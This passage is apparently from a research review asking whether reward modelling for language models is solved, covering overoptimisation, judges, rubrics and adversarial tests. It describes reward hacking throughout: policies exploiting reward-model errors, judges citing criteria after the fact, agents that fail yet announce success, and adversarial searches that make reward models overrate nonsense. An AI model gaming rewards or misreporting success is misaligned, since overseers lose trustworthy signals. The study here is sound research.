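Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that some benchmarks predict overoptimisation quite well. No benchmark of ordinary size could do that if overoptimisation came only from extremely rare errors. The researchers had 14 open reward models choose among up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. The correct answers were known, so they could measure true quality without a gold model.

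They fitted a curve to each reward model's own score, $g(x)$, and another to true quality, $f(x)$, as the number of samples rose. Their degree of overoptimisation is the area between the two curves relative to the area under the true one:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $k$ is the largest $x$ measured. A $\gamma$ near 0 means that the reward model's score tracks true quality closely. Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model took more than 500,000 scored answers, so Kim and colleagues tested whether any of 16 benchmark designs that need fewer scored answers could predict it. The table shows results for some of these designs with one of the study's two policies. An $r^2$ of 1 means that the benchmark score predicts $\gamma$ perfectly.

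| Right answers | Wrong answers | What counts as success | $r^2$ with overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | Right above wrong | 0.03 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Average over all pairs | 0.41 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Right above wrong | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from random models | Right above all wrong | 0.92 |
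| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average over all pairs | 0.89 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every right answer above every wrong one | 0.94 |

The top row copies the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, and the second row follows RM-Bench. RewardBench's design had almost no predictive value, partly because the human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or word fragments) and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Taking answers from several models worked better than restyling a single answer. Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy was a better guide to regret when they used more answers per prompt.

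RewardBench 2 has the same format as the fourth row, so it may predict overoptimisation much better than the original benchmark did. But Kim and colleagues didn't test RewardBench 2, and their own case was easy in some respects, because they drew the benchmark and the overoptimisation test from the same 500 problems and this format is already close to best-of-N. With nine reward models, their approach also predicted best-of-16 results on code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, scores were much less closely related to performance, though the ranking of the reward models was still informative.

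A benchmark design can predict $\gamma$ well but be worse than others at predicting which policy will be best. Designs with an $r^2$ above 0.83 for PPO results predicted $\gamma$ less accurately than one design with an $r^2$ of 0.74. Kim and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to monitor $\gamma$ without making it their target.

### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

A KL penalty limits how common a rare error can become. In the one-in-a-thousand example, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 could give bad answers at most about 22% of the time, while a divergence of 6.9 would allow it to give only bad answers. The penalty also limits real improvements. Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without a penalty had about the same gold score, so the penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. They warn that this result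 may depend heavily on the training settings.

A KL penalty can't make up for a bad reward either. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions using a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length, plus a KL penalty. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. Its responses grew to the length limit, often leaving no room for the answer line. A learned reward model should be harder to exploit than this simple formula.

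Early stopping can avoid the decline if the developer knows where the peak is. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, it would have stopped training at 803, before the policy fell to 501. But the reward model's score can keep rising past the peak, so the developer needs a separate measure of quality. Periodic human comparisons can provide one at a reasonable cost. With 400 comparisons between two versions of a policy, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fairly large decline. *Tail Competition* also proposes a rule for when best-of-N should stop sampling.

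Developers can also weaken the selection instead of stopping it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a version of best-of-N that can be set anywhere between an ordinary sample and the top-scoring answer. It also cites a proof that when standard best-of-N samples many answers, it suffers from reward hacking, which means exploiting a reward model's errors.

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and can use the lowest score, so a bad answer scores well only if every model overrates it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes ensembles for this reason, and Aouad and colleagues cite them among the methods that reduce overoptimisation. If five reward models each overrated one in 1,000 answers and their errors were independent, practically no answer would be overrated by all five. But if all five shared half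 of their errors, they would still all overrate one answer in 2,000, and best-of-1,000 would pick a bad answer 39% of the time, compared with 63% for a single model.

Open reward models are likely to share errors because many of them are derived from the same earlier models. An ensemble of models with different origins should work better than five copies of one model trained with different random seeds, but it costs more to run.

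### Retraining on fresh answers

Retraining uses optimisation to expose the reward model's errors. In the one-in-a-thousand example, only about two of 1,000 random pairs from the original policy would contain exactly one bad answer. After best-of-1,000 selection, about 470 of 1,000 pairs would. If labellers recognise the bad answers, the next reward model has plenty of examples to learn from.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their PPO formula. If a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold score becomes

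$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With the made-up PPO coefficients from earlier ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$), a single reward model gives a peak gain of about 1.4. Covering the same distance in two stages, with a separate reward model for each, gives 2.3, and four stages give 3.2. Each doubling of the number of reward models adds the same gain, so each additional model helps less. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good for the current policy as the original was for the starting policy, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption by retraining. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in later work, where retraining on new human feedback slowed overoptimisation but helped less each time.

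One could reasonably call reward modelling solved even if the models need regular retraining. The original InstructGPT recipe allowed for retraining, and people rely on plenty of other tools that need updates. A developer who uses best-of-16 or stops PPO early may never reach the point where optimising against a good reward model starts to do harm, so for that developer overoptimisation is a known limit on how much to optimise.

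But a recipe that needs several reward models doesn't fit Zhilin Wang's idea of a solved problem, in which nobody has to train another one. The recipe also needs a continuing supply of judgments more reliable than the current reward model's. If a developer used language models to label the fresh answers, as Skywork did for most of its data, the new reward model would learn their mistakes. Human labellers who don't check whether a cited study exists may also prefer answers that invent one, and the next reward model would then learn to score those answers even higher.

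## Reasoning judges, rubrics and tasks outside the standard suites

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it judges might supply the reliable labels that retraining needs. If such judges are good enough, they might also close the remaining gap on the benchmarks. But those benchmarks consist mostly of chat answers, mathematics, code and safety questions, and developers now also need judges for legal documents, software agents and robots.

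### How a written judgment works

Most of the reward models described so far read one answer and output one number. A generative reward model usually receives the prompt and two answers, writes a comparison and ends with a verdict such as "A" or "B", which a short program extracts. Some generative reward models are trained specifically as judges, and others are ordinary chat models instructed to compare answers. The order of the answers can sway the verdict, so careful evaluators run each comparison in both orders and average the results.

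In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide a rubric-based judge's work into three decisions: which criteria matter for the prompt, which answer does better on each criterion, and which answer is better overall. Suppose a tenant wants a polite email of under 100 words asking the landlord to repair the heating.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
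| Under 100 words | No (130) | Yes (80) |
| Asks for a repair date | Yes | No |
| Polite | Yes | Yes |

Each answer wins on one criterion, so the verdict depends on whether the word limit matters more than the date. The rubric makes that trade-off visible, but the judge still has to decide, and people may disagree. The rubric also wouldn't help if answer B gave the wrong address and no criterion covered that.

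A judge's written reasons may have little to do with its verdict. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge with a reward only for the right final verdict, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A judge can earn that reward by picking a winner from superficial cues, such as length, and then declaring that the winner does better on every criterion. To discourage this, they also rewarded the judge for agreeing with a second model that assesses one criterion at a time without access to the overall verdict. With this added reward and guidance from good sample rubrics during training, the judge reached 76.7% on final verdicts and 65.8% on individual criteria. About a third of its verdicts on individual criteria still disagreed with reference evaluations based on human feedback.

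### When rubrics make a judge worse

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write a rubric for each prompt and then use it to judge the answers. This lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 50.6% on RewardBench 2 and from 82.4% to 78.0% on the original RewardBench. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, wrote its own rubrics, its accuracy barely changed on RewardBench 2 and fell by 1.7 points on RewardBench.

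The effect depends on the kind of prompt. When Qwen3-8B used DeepSeek's rubrics, its overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 didn't change, but it gained 11 points on precise instructions (tested on only 60 prompts) and lost 16 on safety. A requirement such as a word limit is easy to write into a rubric. But when a request is dangerous, a rubric that lists what a thorough answer should contain may make the judge less likely to choose the refusal, which the benchmark counts as correct.

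Yue and colleagues sampled 200 failures in each subject area and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash sort them by cause. The two main causes they report are missing criteria (34%) and criteria that were too rigid or irrelevant (24%). They attribute these mostly to writing the rubric from the prompt alone, which makes it hard to anticipate how the answers will differ.

Eval-Skill instead writes one guide for each subject area and reuses it. A strong model analyses the judge's decisions on 100 labelled cases and drafts several procedures for judging. The system tests these on the same cases, keeps the best few, adds principles for particular situations, and makes a final selection. With the guide in its prompt, Qwen3-8B scores 70.5% on the remaining RewardBench 2 prompts, up from 57.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 86.8%, up from 68.3%. These averages leave out the Ties subset, so they aren't directly comparable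 with leaderboard scores.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning the benchmark's conventions. DeepSeek's accuracy on the safety prompts rises from 68% to 96%, but a strong model seems more likely to have learned from 100 cases which answers this benchmark counts as correct than how to recognise danger. Guides also transfer badly between areas with different priorities. The guide for RewardBench 2's Focus subset lowered accuracy on Factuality by about a fifth compared with using no guide. On pairs of medical answers, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained significantly. A developer with 100 good labels for their own task could still find the method very useful, but the gains don't show that the judge has become better in general.

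### Accuracy and cost

Skill-RM, which has the best published RewardBench 2 score outside the Skywork series, also follows a written procedure:

1. Work out what kind of task this is and what form the verdict should take.
2. Choose the criteria that apply.
3. Fetch or run only the relevant resources, such as a checklist, a reference answer or a Python program.
4. Record an observation and a verdict for each criterion.
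5. Fill in a final decision, which a fixed rule converts into a score or a choice.

The procedure seems to matter more than the resources. When Chen and colleagues, the Skill-RM team, put resources directly into the judge's prompt, its average over three benchmarks fell from 83.9 to 81.0. The full procedure raised it to 86.2. Their comparison with other judges includes these results:

| Judge | Parameters | How it judges | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
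|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, standard | 8B | One score per answer | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RRM | 32B | Reasons first, after special training | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | Ordinary judging prompt | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5 | 27B | Written procedure with resources | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

Skill-RM performs about as well as the standard Skywork model, which is less than a third of its size and generates no text. But the 8-billion-parameter judge that Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained scores 75.7 on RM-Bench, 17 points below Skywork's model of the same size, though Skywork's was trained on far more data. The Skill-RM comparison leaves out the leading proprietary models of 2026, so it can't show how well the best reasoning judges could do.

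Reasoning judges also take more compute to run. To choose the best of ten answers, a single-score model reads each answer once and gives it a score. Skill-RM runs a knockout tournament of nine pairwise comparisons, each with several steps. If each comparison took 1,000 words, picking one answer would take 9,000.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation that reasoning requires by sampling several quick responses first. If at least 80% of them agree, the system accepts the majority verdict. Otherwise it writes out several chains of reasoning, and a small single-score model picks the best one. About 58% of the benchmark samples needed no long reasoning, but the saving is smaller than 58% because the quick responses also take computation. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge with a strong bias towards long answers would give the same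 verdict nearly every time.

Written judgment does have a clear advantage on prompts with explicit constraints. IF-RewardBench tests whether a judge can rank answers by how well they follow instructions. Chen and colleagues report that the rank correlation between the judge's order and the correct one is 0.524 for Skill-RM, 0.411 for Qwen3.5 with an ordinary prompt and 0.133 for the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. If there were no ties, these judges would put about 76%, 71% and 57% of pairs in the right order. The Skywork model is therefore not far above guessing on an ordinary text task, which is surprising given its scores on the standard suites.

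### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check a word limit, a mathematical answer or a piece of code, so none of these needs a judge. The program gives the same result every time, regardless of Markdown or a confident tone. Such programs can do some of the checks that reward models do worst, such as whether a response follows precise instructions, the category in which the experimental Skywork model had its lowest RewardBench 2 score.

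However, a program can check only what someone has written a check for. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that operate computers and phones. Each automatically checked task in this area needs its own hand-written program, and many everyday tasks have no outcome that a program can check. Checking only the final answer can also miss errors in the reasoning. Such errors are common in legal analysis, so Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewrote the legal questions in *LEGALREWARDBENCH* to ask for an analysis as well as a conclusion. Two correct answers also get the same reward from such a check, even if one would be much clearer to a client.

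A judge can still use programs to gather evidence, but this doesn't always improve its scores. Giving the ordinary Qwen3.5 judge access to Python raised its RewardBench 2 score by 1.6 points but lowered its scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so its average fell slightly. When used as a training reward for following instructions, Skill-RM produced a policy that averaged 45.9 on three tests, against 44.7 for one trained with VerIF, an earlier reward method based on verification. Program-checked rewards reduce the number of tasks that need a preference model, but the remaining tasks are those on which people are most likely to disagree.

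### Legal answers, software agents and robots

Three benchmarks from 2026 test judges on tasks that the standard suites barely cover. One of them, RRM-Bench-1K, covers robotics and comes from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026).

| | LegalRewardBench | OSReward | RRM-Bench-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, in Chinese | 1,019 records of agents using computers and phones | 1,117 videos of real robots |
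| Main question | Which answer is better? | Did the agent complete the task? | Is the robot gaining or losing ground? |
| Best result | 86.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 89.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.63 out of 1 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |

Around 30 language models wrote the legal answers. Annotators with legal training wrote rubrics based on a reference answer to each question, and a set of rules or a proprietary model scored the answers. Huang and colleagues paired answers with clearly different scores and kept a pair only if a person agreed with the ranking. The standard Skywork model built on Llama scored 70.9%. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 does worse on the standard suites but scored higher here, at 78.1%, possibly because the text is in Chinese.

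For OSReward, agents attempted tasks on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, some taking up to 100 steps. Each judge received the last five screenshots and a text log of the agent's actions and stated reasoning. The best of the 27 judges judged 89.7% of all runs correctly, close to the 90% that Sun and colleagues call a common working threshold for use in training. On a subset of 284 hard runs, it scored 69.7%, no better than answering "failed" every time, and the average judge scored 52%.

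RRM-Bench-1K includes cases in which a robot makes the right movements but fails at the task, such as sweeping a cloth across a table and leaving the stain. Several of its 27 evaluators are good at comparing whole runs. Three of them gave the highest final score to the most complete run in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for a random choice. They are much worse at noticing when a robot loses progress. GPT-6.1 Sol has the best score in the table when gains and losses are averaged, but it detected only 36% of the losses, and only 33% of the losses it reported were real.

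### Noisy labels, missing evidence or hard judgments

Noisy labels probably don't explain the best judge's errors on LegalRewardBench. In a recheck of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time when they didn't call a tie, slightly less often than the best judge agreed with the labels. But each label had already required agreement between the automatic score and a person, so it should be more reliable than one person's opinion. If noisy labels were the cause, the judge should also do worse on tasks where annotators disagree more. Instead, it scored 82.7% on legal writing, where annotators agreed 96% of the time, and 87.0% on legal analysis, where they agreed 65% of the time. The recheck was small, so the agreement rates are rough.

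Missing information accounts for more of the gap. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the reference answers raised its overall accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8%, and its accuracy on decisions, such as predicting a criminal sentence, from 87.5% to 96.1%. These gains overstate what better legal knowledge alone could achieve, because the rubrics used to produce the labels came from the same reference answers. On writing, its accuracy rose by less than three points, and two of the other four judges got worse. Long legal documents therefore seem hard to judge even with a good example for comparison.

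OSReward's labels look fairly solid. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The annotators had disagreed on most of the hard runs, so these were hard for people too, and 69.7% isn't a judge's error rate in ordinary use. Judges accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones, which is too one-sided for labelling errors to be the main cause of their mistakes.

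Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen, and accuracy moved by only two or three points, with no clear trend. Removing the agent's written actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. The judges seem to rely heavily on the agent's own account, so they are likely to pass an agent that fails and then announces success. Combining judges barely helped, because the strongest ones tend to make the same mistakes. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, which is less impressive than it sounds because two judges, one that accepts every run and one that rejects every run, would together reach 100%.

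In robot tasks, the decisive evidence is sometimes out of view, and more than a third of the single-camera views give only partial or insufficient evidence. Liang and colleagues compared good and poor views of the same moments, using the combined measure from the table. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.62 with a good view and 0.56 with a poor one, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna fell from 0.47 to 0.34. Most of the evaluators designed to take several views did better with extra cameras. Poor views therefore explain part of the problem, but scores are far from 1 even with good views.

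None of the evaluators could report that the evidence was insufficient, and many still reported progress when the camera showed nothing relevant. This is partly a design fault in the test and the evaluators, since a judge that can't see the table should be able to report that. Other errors weren't caused by the camera view. Drops are fairly easy to recognise, but putting an object in the wrong place looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction. Even the specialised evaluators that responded best to such mistakes caught at most half of them.

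### New problems or a moving task?

Reward modelling was arguably solved for chat, and people then added new problems. Nobody expected a model trained on chat answers to judge what a robot does, and the new problems may yield to familiar methods. Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter open model on about 97,000 labelled examples of computer use. Its accuracy on OSReward rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, and on the hard runs from 39.4% to 60.2%. It also did better than general open models on three older benchmarks that weren't part of its training. The 51,200 judgments in a modest training run would cost about $68 with this model, compared with $2,300 with GPT-5.5. If each new field needs only a good dataset and a few weeks of training, the remaining work looks more like engineering than an open research problem.

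This applies better to robots and computer use than to text. People do ask chatbots legal questions and give them prompts with several constraints, and the standard Skywork model is weak on both. On this reading, reward modelling for chat is solved only for the kinds of prompt in the standard suites.

The other reading is that judging gets harder as policies improve, so no reward model can solve it permanently. As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes, and their remaining failures are less obvious because they look more like success. OSReward's hard runs include many failed attempts that look like completed ones.

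Results from robotics offer some support. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three robot reward models with human rankings of real robot runs. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs as people did when the task was picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% when it was tool use. Guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortage of failed runs in the training data, so adding more might help. However, their comparison varies the task, not the skill of the policy. Human rankings may also be less consistent on the harder tasks, which would lower agreement even if the models were no worse.

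Judges improve as well, because developers build them from the same language models as the policies. GPT-4o got 39.4% of OSReward's hard runs right, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 69.7%. So far there is no evidence that policies must always improve faster than their judges. But the experiments on overoptimisation showed that a fixed reward model does fall behind a policy trained against it. Liang and colleagues add that harder optimisation needs a better judge. A judge that chooses between finished runs only has to rank them correctly, but one that rewards a robot moment by moment also has to lower its score as soon as the robot undoes its work. Otherwise the policy can learn to collect reward for progress it later loses.

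The second reading is more convincing for long tasks and strong optimisation, although it is compatible with having a good judge at each stage. A developer would have to keep collecting labels on the current policy's failures. If language models supply those labels, comparing one model's labels with another's removes only some of the mistakes. Sun and colleagues labelled their training data this way, keeping only the runs on which several strong judges agreed, about 85% of them. A failed run that convinced all the judges would still have entered the data as a success.

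## Tests that could show the problem open or solved

A test result helps show whether reward modelling is solved if it would be likely were the problem solved and unlikely were it still open, or the reverse. More high scores on public benchmarks won't settle the question if mediocre reward models can get them too. More informative tests include private test sets, response pairs chosen because reward models disagree about them, training runs that differ only in the reward model, and deliberate searches for responses that a reward model scores too highly.

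### How far a result should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that reward modelling is solved, and an 80% chance that the leading models are merely fitted to the tests. Suppose also that a near-perfect public score has a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. These numbers are invented. After seeing such a score, the person's belief in "solved" should be

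$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.19}{0.67} \approx 28\%$$

The score would be almost certain if reward modelling were solved, but it would also be fairly likely if the problem were still open, so it raises the probability that the problem is solved by only 8 points. The table compares this score with a test that models fitted to the benchmarks would usually fail.

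| Result | Probability if solved | Probability if fitted | Belief in "solved" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High public score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28% |
| Low public score | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3% |
| Pass on the harder test | 0.80 | 0.10 | 67% |
| Fail on the harder test | 0.20 | 0.90 | 5% |

A public benchmark can therefore do a good job of showing that the problem is open, even though a pass says little.

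Seven high scores would raise the belief to 86% if each were independent evidence. But a developer who fits a model to one benchmark has probably fitted it to the others too. If a fitted model that does well on the first benchmark has a 90% chance of doing well on each of the rest, the seven scores raise the belief to only 35%.

Writing the prediction down beforehand also helps, as does looking for other explanations that predict the same result. Zhilin Wang's edit of JudgeBench followed from a clear prediction, but a model would also have lost points if the edit had simply made the answers harder for it to read.

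### Private test sets

A private test set checks whether a high public score reflects general ability. The host writes new pairs to the same specification as a public benchmark, keeps them secret and scores each reward model on both sets. Matching scores are evidence that reward modelling is solved, and a clear drop on the private set is evidence that it isn't.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, shows how to organise this. It releases one part of its 1,670 questions, keeps a second part secret for the leaderboard, and reserves 672 more to replace the secret part if it leaks. To check whether a model was trained on the test, it compares the model's scores on the released and secret parts. The gap was at most 0.16 points for the first 13 models. The paper contrasts this with GSM1k, a private rebuild of a public arithmetic test, on which several model families scored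 up to 13% lower than on the public test.

Reward models need to be checked for leaked test items even when their developers filter the preference data carefully, because the base model may already have been trained on those items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found base models that could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When leaked items earned no credit, some models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed. A reward model built on such a base model could inherit the memorised items.

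The labels needn't cost much. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-annotated pair cost them between $0.10 and $0.70. At those prices, a private version of RewardBench with 3,000 pairs and three labels per pair would cost between $900 and $6,300, and it would be large enough to detect a drop of a little over one point from a score of 97.8%. Pairs that need a lawyer or a doctor to label them would cost far more.

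A drop in scores can mislead if the new pairs are harder, so the host should have people answer both sets. Developers can also gradually fit their models to a secret set by keeping whatever changes raise their scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. If 10,000 entries each had a true success rate of 30% and their scores varied independently, the best would score about 48% by luck. Real entries resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but a host should still limit entries. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data during the competition and their scores on the rest only when it ends.

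Matching scores on the public and private sets can mislead too. A reward model that relies on the LaTeX boxes in RewardBench's mathematics pairs would do equally well on a private set built the same way, so the comparison can rule out memorised items but not reliance on how the pairs were made. A pass therefore supports "good enough for ordinary use" only if the new pairs also resemble ordinary use, and it is almost no evidence of how the model would perform under strong optimisation.

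### Pairs on which reward models disagree

When two reward models both score above 95%, most test pairs don't help in choosing between them because both models get those pairs right. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, label only the pairs where two models disagree most.

They took 1,000 prompts from six existing benchmarks, rewrote them to make contamination less likely, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every answer, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models $A$ and $B$ and answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

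$$D = \big|\,[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)] - [s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)]\,\big|$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rescaled scores. On a question about a lemming jumping off a cliff, the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model gave two answers 0.907 and 0.319, while the reward model ArmoRM gave them 0.596 and 0.745. The gaps are 0.588 and −0.149, so $D$ is about 0.74.

The researchers compared ten reward models in all 45 possible pairs. For each pair, they took the ten largest discrepancies, which made 450 comparisons, and had Claude Sonnet 4 pick the better answer in each. A reward model won a comparison if its choice matched Claude's and the other model's didn't. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the wins into a ranking.

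Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter model scored highest, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its contested pairs. The table compares the agreement rates of five of the other models with their RewardBench 2 scores, as reported by Liu and colleagues and Malik and colleagues.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement on contested pairs (%) | Rank of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8 | 2 |
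| First Skywork series, Llama 8B | 73.1 | 44.1 | 6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 37.6 | 7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3B | 74.7 | 26.0 | 9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B standard | 84.1 | 24.9 | 10 |

The model with the best RewardBench 2 score finished last, behind even a small reward model from 2023. The ranking was stable when the researchers repeated the experiment with new prompts and answers. It also doesn't seem to depend on using Claude as the judge. On 200 of the pairs, Claude agreed with two other language-model judges at least 95% of the time, and with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

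When two reward models prefer different answers, one of them must disagree with the judge, so the ten agreement rates would average almost exactly 50% even if all ten models were excellent. The Skywork model's agreement rate of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that it is usually wrong. The competition can rank reward models, but the agreement rates alone can't show whether the best one is good enough.

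Many of the disagreements may also be matters of taste. Both answers about the lemming explain that mass suicide is a myth, and the Skywork model preferred the shorter one. In another published example, it preferred a rhyming poem for Women's Day to a bolder one in free verse. If good reward models agree wherever there is a right answer, the largest remaining disagreements will be over style. The five examples are also unreliable, because in two of them the models' stated preferences contradict the printed scores.

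Some of the disagreements seem to be about more than taste. Luo and colleagues further trained a reward model on 4,500 contested pairs labelled by Claude, and its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9. Its Math score rose by 4.5 points, but that is only about eight questions.

Testing whether the problem is solved would require several human votes on each contested pair. If people split evenly on nearly all the pairs, this method would find few clear errors in the leading reward models. If people mostly agree and the leading model often disagrees with them, it still makes errors that a better judge could avoid. Luo and colleagues report the majority verdict of three people but not how often the three agreed.

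Three votes on each of 450 pairs would cost less than $1,000 at Skywork's prices. The number of pairings grows quickly, however, and 30 reward models would need 4,350 pairs. The method cannot detect errors that all the models share. Since so many open reward models have the same ancestors, a lack of disagreement would be weak evidence that they are right. The competition is most relevant to saturation, because it can still rank models when a fixed benchmark no longer can. With enough human votes, it would also provide some evidence about ordinary use.

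### Training one policy with each reward model

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang suggests testing reward models by training the same policy with each one, keeping everything else the same. People then compare the trained policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote which. Wang considers this test very resource-intensive.

Frick and colleagues have already run a version of this test, the Chatbot Arena trial with nine reward models. They drew the rank of each rejected answer at random but used the same rank for every reward model, which kept the comparison fair. The trained policies' Arena scores have margins of error of about ±10 points, small compared with the 44-point gap between the best and the worst. The best policy came within 12 points of Meta's unmodified 70-billion-parameter model.

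The trial ranks reward models by their usefulness, but it doesn't show how much better they could get. If several produce equally good policies, they may all be as good as a reward model can be, or they may share the same limits. To help tell which, one could add a policy trained on people's own choices among the 16 answers to each prompt. Finding the best of 16 by knockout takes 15 comparisons, so 8,000 prompts would need 120,000 human judgments, costing $12,000 to $84,000 at Skywork's prices. If voters couldn't tell that policy from one trained with the leading reward model, this would be strong evidence that reward modelling is solved for ordinary use. A clear preference for the policy trained on human choices would show that reward models can still improve.

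The results may not carry over to other policies or training methods. Reward models that help one policy can do little for another, so the trial needs at least two or three policies. Frick and colleagues used DPO, so the reward model never scored the new answers the policy learned to write, and the policy had little chance to exploit the reward model's errors. They warn that other training methods may need different qualities in a reward model.

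A longer PPO run, with people judging the policy at regular intervals, would test whether reward modelling is solved in the most demanding sense. If people's ratings rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, that would be evidence against it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a cheaper test, in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward. This test will miss overoptimisation if both models overrate the same answers, because their scores will rise together.

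### Searching for bad answers that score well

One can also look for a reward model's worst errors directly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write answers that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. The policy's reward was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

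Here $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ the second model's score, and $T(x)$ the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt. The weight $\lambda$ is usually above 1, and the constant $C$ is large enough that the policy always does better by clearing the threshold.

An attack succeeds if the target reward model scores an answer above one that people, or a trusted judge, consider better. The search succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models from RewardBench. These models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. One of the three, Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter model, later ranked first of ten in Luo and colleagues' competition, which used contested answers from ordinary chatbots. Doing well on such answers evidently doesn't prevent a reward model from overrating nonsense.

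Ordinary training rarely finds the answers that an adversarial search finds. In an experiment with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the target model scored the answer above average and the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below average. Their search always succeeded on test prompts, while a policy trained for three times as long as was best for quality succeeded only 1.3% of the time. A successful search is therefore strong evidence that reward modelling is unsolved in the most demanding sense, but weak evidence that it is unsolved for best-of-four sampling or a short PPO run.

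A search that finds no bad answers is harder to interpret. If it fails on all 128 of its test prompts, its true success rate could still be about 2%, and another search might do much better. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports a search that edited rejected answers until they outscored the chosen ones, trying up to 256 candidates at each of 512 steps. The paper found that smaller search budgets can make reward models look more robust than they are. It also found that training a model against one kind of attack often failed to protect it from others.

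Developers can train a reward model on the bad answers that a search finds. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such answers to the training data in each round, and after two rounds their search no longer succeeded. The new reward models were better, since policies could train on them for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. But a reward model trained against one search will probably pass that search even if it isn't robust in general, so only a different search would then test its robustness.

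The search also can't expose an error that both reward models make. Disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on answers from the search (−0.70). This gives some support to Luo and colleagues' decision to test only the largest disagreements.

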